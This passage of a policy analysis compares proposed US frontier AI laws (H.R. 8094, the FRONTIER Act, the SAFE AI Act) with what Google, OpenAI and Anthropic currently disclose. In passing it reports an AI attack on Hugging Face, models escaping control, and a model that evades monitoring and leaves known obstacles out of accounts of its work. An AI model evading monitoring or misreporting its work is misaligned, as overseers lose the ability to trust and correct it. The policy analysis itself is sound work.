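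In 2025, a critic of a transparency law could say that it would only require what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already did. By the summer of 2026, people who wanted stronger rules cited the same overlap to object that such a law would do too little about the risk. A developer could find that its model can break into well-protected computer systems, publish the finding accurately and on time, release the model anyway, and still fully comply with a law that only requires disclosure.

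People who raise either objection expect a disclosure law to change little at the leading companies. Those who think voluntary practice is adequate will see no need for a law, while those who think it is dangerous will want a stronger one. Their agreement on this point is therefore not, by itself, a reason for Congress to leave things as they are.

Disclosure would still matter under a stronger law, because an auditor or regulator has to know what a company tested before judging whether the results are acceptable. Bogen called transparency a "foundational piece of any effort" to write a national framework. Requiring only disclosure also limits the damage from a badly written rule, because a poor disclosure rule mostly wastes a company's time, while a poor safety standard can let a dangerous model pass or keep a useful one from the public.

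### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. The bill sorts companies into three groups, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*:

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model and report critical safety incidents.
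- A *large frontier developer* also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a compliance audit every year, publish a redacted audit report, and tell the government about catastrophic risks from its models, including from internal use.
- A *very large frontier developer* has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also keep an IVO that continually assesses whether its safeguards are adequate.

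Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin said the bill targeted only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A spending threshold addresses the objection about small firms better than a user count does, because an app that cost little to build can quickly become popular. But a company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending tests, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would have to file transparency and incident reports but would not need a framework or an audit. Under U.S. Congress' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), spending on security and evaluation also counts toward the spending threshold, so a company just below the threshold could cross it by testing its models more thoroughly.

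Under the bill, incident reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control, and the summary includes no requirement that anyone be injured. The definition would probably have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which did not meet California's threshold for a report. But the report would have gone to officials, and the public might have learned nothing from it.

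Under the FRONTIER Act, the US attorney general, and any state attorney general who opted in, could seek up to $1 million per violation per day. The daily penalty removes SB 53's uncertainty about how to count violations. If the act had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's 22-day delay could have cost it up to $22 million, which is about half an hour of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. That is large enough to justify hiring more people to write reports but too small to determine when Google releases a model.

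For the largest companies, the IVO would judge whether safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The summary defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In an invented example, an auditor puts a model's benefits at $20 billion and the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 10%. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model could pass, even though many people would find that chance intolerable. The test would allow more risk for more useful models, even if the people at risk are not the ones who benefit.

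The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require written findings, and the Secretary could renew it only with new written findings. Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million per day. The developer could demand a quick hearing and appeal to the courts. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds.

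Andrew Freedman, who heads the group Fathom, argued that a competitive market of independent verifiers would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. His comment appears in a collection of favorable reactions chosen by Trahan's office and archived by Capitol Releases. Competition among auditors could weaken the checks, since a developer choosing between two auditors may prefer the more lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this through federal licensing and an annual report to Congress on the auditors' independence.

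The June draft protected employees and contractors who reported violations. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new rules.

These are the main differences between the three House proposals:

| | H.R. 8094 (March) | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
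|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any of four conditions, including 10 million monthly users or 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in revenue; more duties above $500 million | 10²⁶ operations; more duties at two higher levels of revenue and spending |
| Public disclosures | Training data, computing power, risks, benchmark results | Framework and transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports and redacted audit reports |
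| Outside audits | None | Every six months for large developers | Every year for large developers; continual assessment for the largest |
| Enforcer | FTC | US attorney general and, in some cases, state ones | US attorney general and state ones who opt in |
| Maximum penalty | Existing FTC penalties | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for violating an emergency order |
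| State law | No preemption clause | No enforcement of laws on model development for three years | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Later history | Referred to committee | Became the FRONTIER Act | Revised by Trahan in November |

### Preemption as a bargain

The June and July proposals would exempt companies from a growing number of state laws. In return, people worried about AI would get federal duties on those companies, with daily penalties for violations. Whether this is a good exchange depends on what the states would otherwise have done.

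Obernolte and Trahan argued in a joint article, quoted by DLA Piper, that protections "that depend on your zip code are not enough". This argument is weak for published documents, which people in every state can already read online. It is stronger for audits, which only Illinois requires, and for enforcement, which depends on officials in three states. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* argues for one federal baseline in place of a patchwork of state laws. A patchwork is a real drawback, but so far these three states have largely copied one another.

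Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged it harmful overall because of its preemption clause. Bullock's two judgments are consistent if one expects states to keep improving their laws.

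The attack on Hugging Face shows how preemption could help at first and hurt later. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act before July 2026, the government would probably have received a report that California did not require. But some later incident will probably fall outside the federal definition too. Under the July bill, states could not then impose a stricter rule, and only Congress or the Commerce Department could close the gap. California replaced a vetoed bill in a year, while Congress has not yet passed any frontier AI law.

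The July bill narrowed the preemption clause. It would bar new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk from frontier models, but preserve laws on children, government purchasing and how people use AI. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. Levine's employer, the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill "unusually promising".

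The summary is unclear about whether states could keep their existing laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations", which suggests that California could keep SB 53, but the summary also lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause. If "new" means new laws, the Act would leave existing state laws in place and block further ones. If it means any duty beyond the federal ones, the Act could also remove existing state requirements, and whether a company kept its current duties in California would depend entirely on the federal replacement.

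### September: a Senate disclosure bill and a demand for binding standards

In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a September committee vote on the bill and, after the Hugging Face attack, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

On September 16, ARI and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They called the companies' recent voluntary commitments a step forward but said they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI 2026). The groups wanted the government to set safety standards, independent auditors to check compliance, and states to keep the right to go further. Signatories ranged from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the Institute for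 Family Studies.

The groups also wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models could do. That exaggerates, because in August Anthropic had published a Risk Report covering unreleased models, and OpenAI had announced Astra's dangerous capabilities. The groups' complaint that companies had not been fully open about models escaping control is better founded, because several companies revealed such incidents only after OpenAI's became public.

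Eight days later, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford announced a bipartisan bill that was still mainly about disclosure. It would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). The four had written to companies nine months earlier to ask for better system cards, and had evidently since decided that a request was not enough.

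The senators' bill and the groups' letter need not conflict. The senators were mainly concerned about chatbots that encouraged children to harm themselves, and parents may be able to act on a clear warning about these chatbots. A warning that a model could help someone attack a power grid is much less useful to the people who depend on the grid.

### December: the leading bills move beyond disclosure

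By October, some Republicans also wanted measures that went beyond disclosure. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the committee that received H.R. 8094, supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Some Democrats feared that Republicans would rush a bill of their own through Congress between the November elections and January. One possibility was a bill that Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating, but the two seemed far from agreement.

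Trahan issued a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues grouped the bill with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a release, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. It no longer overrides stronger state rules, which meets the September letter's demand on state law, but it does not meet the letter's demand for standards set by the government.

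The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Two of the draft's three sponsors, Beyer and Jacobs, had introduced H.R. 8094 less than nine months earlier, in March, which would have left every decision about releasing a model to its developer.

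Without preemption of state laws, the bills offer companies less in return for new duties and may be harder to pass. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act by early December, although Trahan said they were still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. The White House asked in March for a federal framework that would displace state laws, and President Trump could veto a bill that did not.

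A stronger law may also take longer to take effect. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. None of the bills is close to becoming law. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Democratic-controlled House and Senate.

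## December 2026: the bills compared with what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish now

Whether these bills would be redundant depends partly on what the companies already publish. H.R. 8094 is the easiest to check because section 2(b) lists eight kinds of information that the FTC's rules would have to cover. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, has five main duties that can be checked in a similar way.

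### The newest documents

Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates the Gemini 4 Argon card to October 13, 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the same day, describes Google's approach to the model's safety and security. Google's longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on safeguards, outside testing and the risk of misuse. Google has since introduced another model, which *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents as a cheaper way to get frontier-level performance.

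The index lists 16 Gemini cards dated 2026, many of them for small or specialized models. It has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released "as an experimental model only", according to a footnote. The old distinction between experimental and finished models therefore still explains a missing card.

OpenAI published its newest system card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on November 17. It covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's training data in a separate document, the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and wrote there that the details would also apply to all later releases of the same model.

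Anthropic announced its newest models on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply to use Mythos. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the system card summarizes the model's training and includes tests for biological threats and cyberattacks, as well as a report by METR on what the model can do.

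### H.R. 8094, item by item

The table below marks an item "published" if a company's documents supply everything the bill lists under it, and "partly" if they supply at least one element but not all. No item is marked "absent", because that would require showing that no public document from the company contains any of it, which is hard when a company spreads information over many web pages. A dash means that the cited documents don't show whether the company publishes the item, so the totals are minimums. If the newest card does not settle an item, an earlier card counts, and the table names it.

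Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promised more information about training data and intended uses than earlier cards. Its *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a card from August 2026, gives the model's knowledge cutoff date. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2 and outlines where its training data came from and how OpenAI processed it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, states that Anthropic keeps data from the use of Fable models for 30 days to monitor safety.

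| Item in H.R. 8094 | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Existing law that overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources and collection of training data; data kept during use | Partly (Gemini 3 Pro card) | Partly (EU summary) | Partly (product page) | California AB 2013; EU |
| 2. Size and composition of the data | — | Partly (EU summary) | — | California AB 2013; EU |
| 3. Data governance | — | Partly (GPT-5.2 card) | — | EU, in part |
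| 4. Purposes, limits and risks; versions; knowledge cutoff; response to incidents | Partly (Argon report; Gemini 3.7 Flash card) | Partly (GPT-6.2 card) | Partly (Fable 5.2 card, per Mowshowitz) | California SB 53, in part |
| 5. Languages | — | — | — | California SB 53 |
| 6. Alignment with a federal standard or a model specification | Partly (Argon report) | Partly (GPT-6.2 card) | Partly (product page) | California SB 53, in part |
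| 7. Test performance, including in 12 listed fields | Partly, at least 2 fields (Argon report) | Partly, at least 4 fields (GPT-6 Astra card) | Partly, at least 2 fields (Fable 5.2 card, per Mowshowitz) | California SB 53, for catastrophic risks |
| 8. Computing power | — | — | — | None that requires publication |
| **Shown at least in part** | **4 of 8** | **6 of 8** | **4 of 8** | |

The totals are not a ranking of the companies. OpenAI's two extra items both concern training data, and one comes from a summary that EU law requires. Google and Anthropic must publish the same kind of summary, which could replace some of their dashes. Disclosure of languages is also probably better than the table suggests, because SB 53 already requires each new transparency report to list them.

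### Where a reader could mark differently

If partial answers earned nothing, none of the three companies would get credit for any item based on the documents cited. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, applied this stricter rule to one indicator. It gave Google zero points for describing its training data only in general terms when the indicator asked for its five largest sources of usage data, meaning data from its own products.

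The sixth item is the easiest to satisfy. It covers how a company aligns its model with the federal AI Risk Management Framework, a similar government-approved standard, or "the model specification of any covered entity", including the model's guardrails. A company's own specification counts, so a developer could write its own standard and then describe how it complies. The table's marks for this item are based on descriptions of guardrails. Counting only outside standards would remove those marks, leaving Google and Anthropic with three items and OpenAI with five.

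The fourth item is an overview of past edits to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep change logs, but these record changes to the card rather than the model. For example, six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings. Anthropic corrected errors in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 within two days of publishing it, including a wrong model name on some charts. Such logs help readers trust the document, but they would not show that a company had retrained the model after publishing it.

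The table also doesn't measure how easily people can find the information. In its card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google gives the model's knowledge cutoff as March 2026 but warns that it may be January 2025 in some subjects. Readers have to open the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash for more on the model's limitations and acceptable uses. The central FTC website proposed in H.R. 8094 would make this information easier to find.

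### Which of these documents a law already requires

SB 53 requires this year's cards, so the cards for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, released in November and December 2025, are better evidence of voluntary practice. But Newsom had already signed the law by then, and Google and OpenAI knew its requirements were coming.

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework because of the law, but its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. Google's report on Argon is harder to classify as required or voluntary. Its title resembles that of the "Safety and Security Model Report" that signatories of the EU code send to the AI Office, but the EU does not normally require companies to publish such reports in full.

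Training data shows most clearly what a law can add. In the GPT-5.2 card of December 11, 2025, OpenAI named only broad sources, namely public information on the internet, information from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. That description would fit many large language models. EU rules already required a fuller account, but the first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, 2026, 231 days after the card and three days before the European Commission gained the power to impose fines. GPT-6 Astra came out after that power took effect, and its summary is dated September 2, one day before its system card.

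OpenAI may have just needed time to learn to complete a new form, and two models are a small sample. Still, the dates fit the view that a disclosure rule works much better once somebody can enforce it. They also count against the claim that companies were already covering this subject voluntarily.

### What H.R. 8094 would copy, add and leave out

On content, H.R. 8094 would mostly duplicate existing duties to disclose the sources and size of training data, languages and intended uses, and tests of catastrophic risks. It would require a "sufficiently detailed summary" of data sources, the same wording as in the EU's AI Act, so the FTC could accept a document that a company had already written for Europe.

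The public figure for computing power would be new and would have shown whether GPT-4.1 was above SB 53's threshold. The bill could also add test results on elections, loans, hiring, education and public services, which are outside the severe risks that the companies' safety frameworks track. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra goes somewhat beyond those risks, with chapters on health and users under 18. In a separate overview, OpenAI reported that the model applied age-appropriate limits more consistently than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

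However, the bill calls for results on "public or industry standard benchmarks", and these may not exist for subjects like public services. It also covers a field only if the model answers questions on it. A company might not have to report any results on lending if its model were designed to decline every question about loans, even if the model sometimes answered them.

The larger mismatch is in emphasis. The first three of the bill's eight items concern data, but the GPT-6 Astra card's chapter on data and training is only about a page long. Its chapter on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning and actions runs from page 43 to page 70. The card also includes results from two outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, on how well the model behaves as intended.

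Some of these findings reflect poorly on OpenAI. It reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests and more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). H.R. 8094 covers such results only in its fourth item, under "foreseen limitations or risks", which a company might satisfy with one sentence. OpenAI could drop most of those 27 pages and still comply, so the bill would do little to preserve the disclosures that matter most to someone worried about losing control of a model.

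Companies could also redact part of what the bill requires. The exceptions for security and public safety in the text from U.S. Congress would cover many details of tests on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Computing power would be harder to hide because the bill has no exception for trade secrets, though a company might try to stretch the phrase "security of the covered entity" to cover it. The FTC could collect sensitive material without publishing it, so regulators might see some results that the public could not.

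The comparison cannot show that voluntary disclosure covers the industry well, since it leaves out less transparent competitors such as xAI and Meta. The FTC's power to act against a company that failed to publish would matter most for the items that no other law requires companies to disclose.

### The FRONTIER Act's main duties

The three companies look much the same when compared with the FRONTIER Act, so one column of marks is enough:

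| Duty | Mark for all three | What the companies do now | Existing US state law | What the act would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Published | Each has one | California | Federal minimum contents |
| Comply with it | Partly | Each publishes its own assessments | California | Federal enforcement and daily penalties |
| Report when releasing a model | Published | Each publishes a card | California | Little |
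| Report critical safety incidents | Partly | Each has disclosed or confirmed some | California, with a narrower definition | Reports to the Commerce Department, including loss of control without injury |
| Undergo an independent compliance audit | Apparently absent | Each has promised to hire an auditor | Illinois, from 2028 | An annual audit and a redacted public report |

The first mark could become less favorable. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Until those requirements exist, nobody can know whether the current frameworks would meet them. Trahan's November revision may also change the details.

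A card by itself is least convincing on the duty of compliance. OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 models met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks and wrote that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet". Readers can compare this with the Preparedness Framework, but they must rely largely on OpenAI's own judgment of whether the safeguards were sufficient. Outside testers do not resolve this problem, because METR can report what Mythos 5.2 can do without examining whether Anthropic followed its policy.

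The act permits broader redactions than H.R. 8094 does. Developers may redact trade secrets and "risk-prevention mechanisms". A developer could therefore report that its model was dangerous and its safeguards adequate, but redact the description of the safeguards. There are good reasons to allow this, since a detailed description would help people get around the safeguards. But it makes the audit the act's most valuable addition, because an auditor could check what the public report left out.

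### Models that a company never sells

H.R. 8094 covers a company that "provides use of or services from" a qualifying model, and the public disclosures concern "each foundation model provided by the entity". A developer could train its most capable model yet, use it for a year to write software and run experiments, and never offer it to anyone else. The bill would still cover the developer because of its other products, but it probably wouldn't require the developer to disclose anything to the public about that model.

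The text gives the FTC some room to disagree. The rules must improve transparency "before commercial deployment and during the lifecycle of the system", and a model's life includes the months its developer spends using it. The bill also describes inference as a user operating a model to get a result, and does not require the user to be a customer, so an engineer at the company could count. But in ordinary language a company provides a service to somebody else, and "before commercial deployment" most naturally describes a model on its way to market. A developer would have a strong case in court if the FTC tried to regulate purely internal models on this basis.

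The gap is limited to models that stay within the company and does not include restricted releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms, with different levels of safeguards. Under H.R. 8094, Anthropic would have to make disclosures about Mythos even if only ten approved organizations used it, provided that the model could perform sufficiently dangerous tasks or exceeded the computing threshold. Fable's safeguards would not exempt it, because the bill covers a model regardless of whether safeguards block its unsafe capabilities.

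Current voluntary practice only partly covers internal use. The cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 both have a section on it, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's internal controls on the GPT-6.2 models resemble those for customers. But the section in the GPT-6 Astra card is less than a page long, and both cards describe models that OpenAI went on to release. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was "deploying externally" that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had met it earlier. Internal use matters most for this capability, because a developer can use a model to improve other models without releasing it.

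The FRONTIER Act defines a developer by what it has trained, so it does not need to define who "provides" a model. The public could read how a large developer's framework governs internal use, but not necessarily the company's reports to the government on catastrophic risks from that use. Congress could make a similar change to H.R. 8094, for example by requiring a short disclosure a fixed number of weeks after a developer starts using a model. Companies would object that this would reveal their unreleased products to competitors. A confidential report would meet that objection, but the public could not read it.

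### Whether a minimum could become a maximum

A disclosure law could also lead companies to publish less. Once Congress lists what they must disclose, their lawyers may advise them to disclose nothing more. H.R. 8094 would make that fairly safe, because a system card with the required information could be enough to comply. If OpenAI cut its card down to the bill's eight items, readers might learn more about training data but much less about how the model behaves when it appears to be unobserved.

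The FRONTIER Act would give large developers a reason to promise only the minimum, because they could be fined for breaking any promise in the frameworks they publish. In an invented example, a framework contains 25 optional promises, each with a 2% chance of being broken in a given year, and a breach lasts 30 days. The company would average one breach every two years. At $1 million per day, its fines would average $15 million a year, compared with $500,000 if California counted each breach as one violation and imposed its maximum. Higher penalties make a company more likely to keep its existing promises but less likely to make new ones. It could also move its more ambitious promises into a separate voluntary policy like Anthropic's.

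So far there is little sign that legal minimums have made these companies publish less. OpenAI kept a chapter on training data in its cards after it began publishing the EU summaries. Its GPT-6 Astra card, issued eight months after SB 53 took effect, goes well beyond what the law requires. Google's habit of referring readers to an earlier card isn't necessarily an effort to do the minimum, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card did much the same before the law took effect, describing the company's safety measures as largely unchanged from previous models.

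None of this isolates the effect of the law. Models are far more capable in 2026 than they were in 2025, so the companies had more to report, and the attack on Hugging Face brought much closer scrutiny. Companies have also been under little pressure to cut optional material, because no government appears to have fined a developer under a frontier transparency law. A better test will come after the first large fine, particularly if a company is fined for breaking a voluntary promise.
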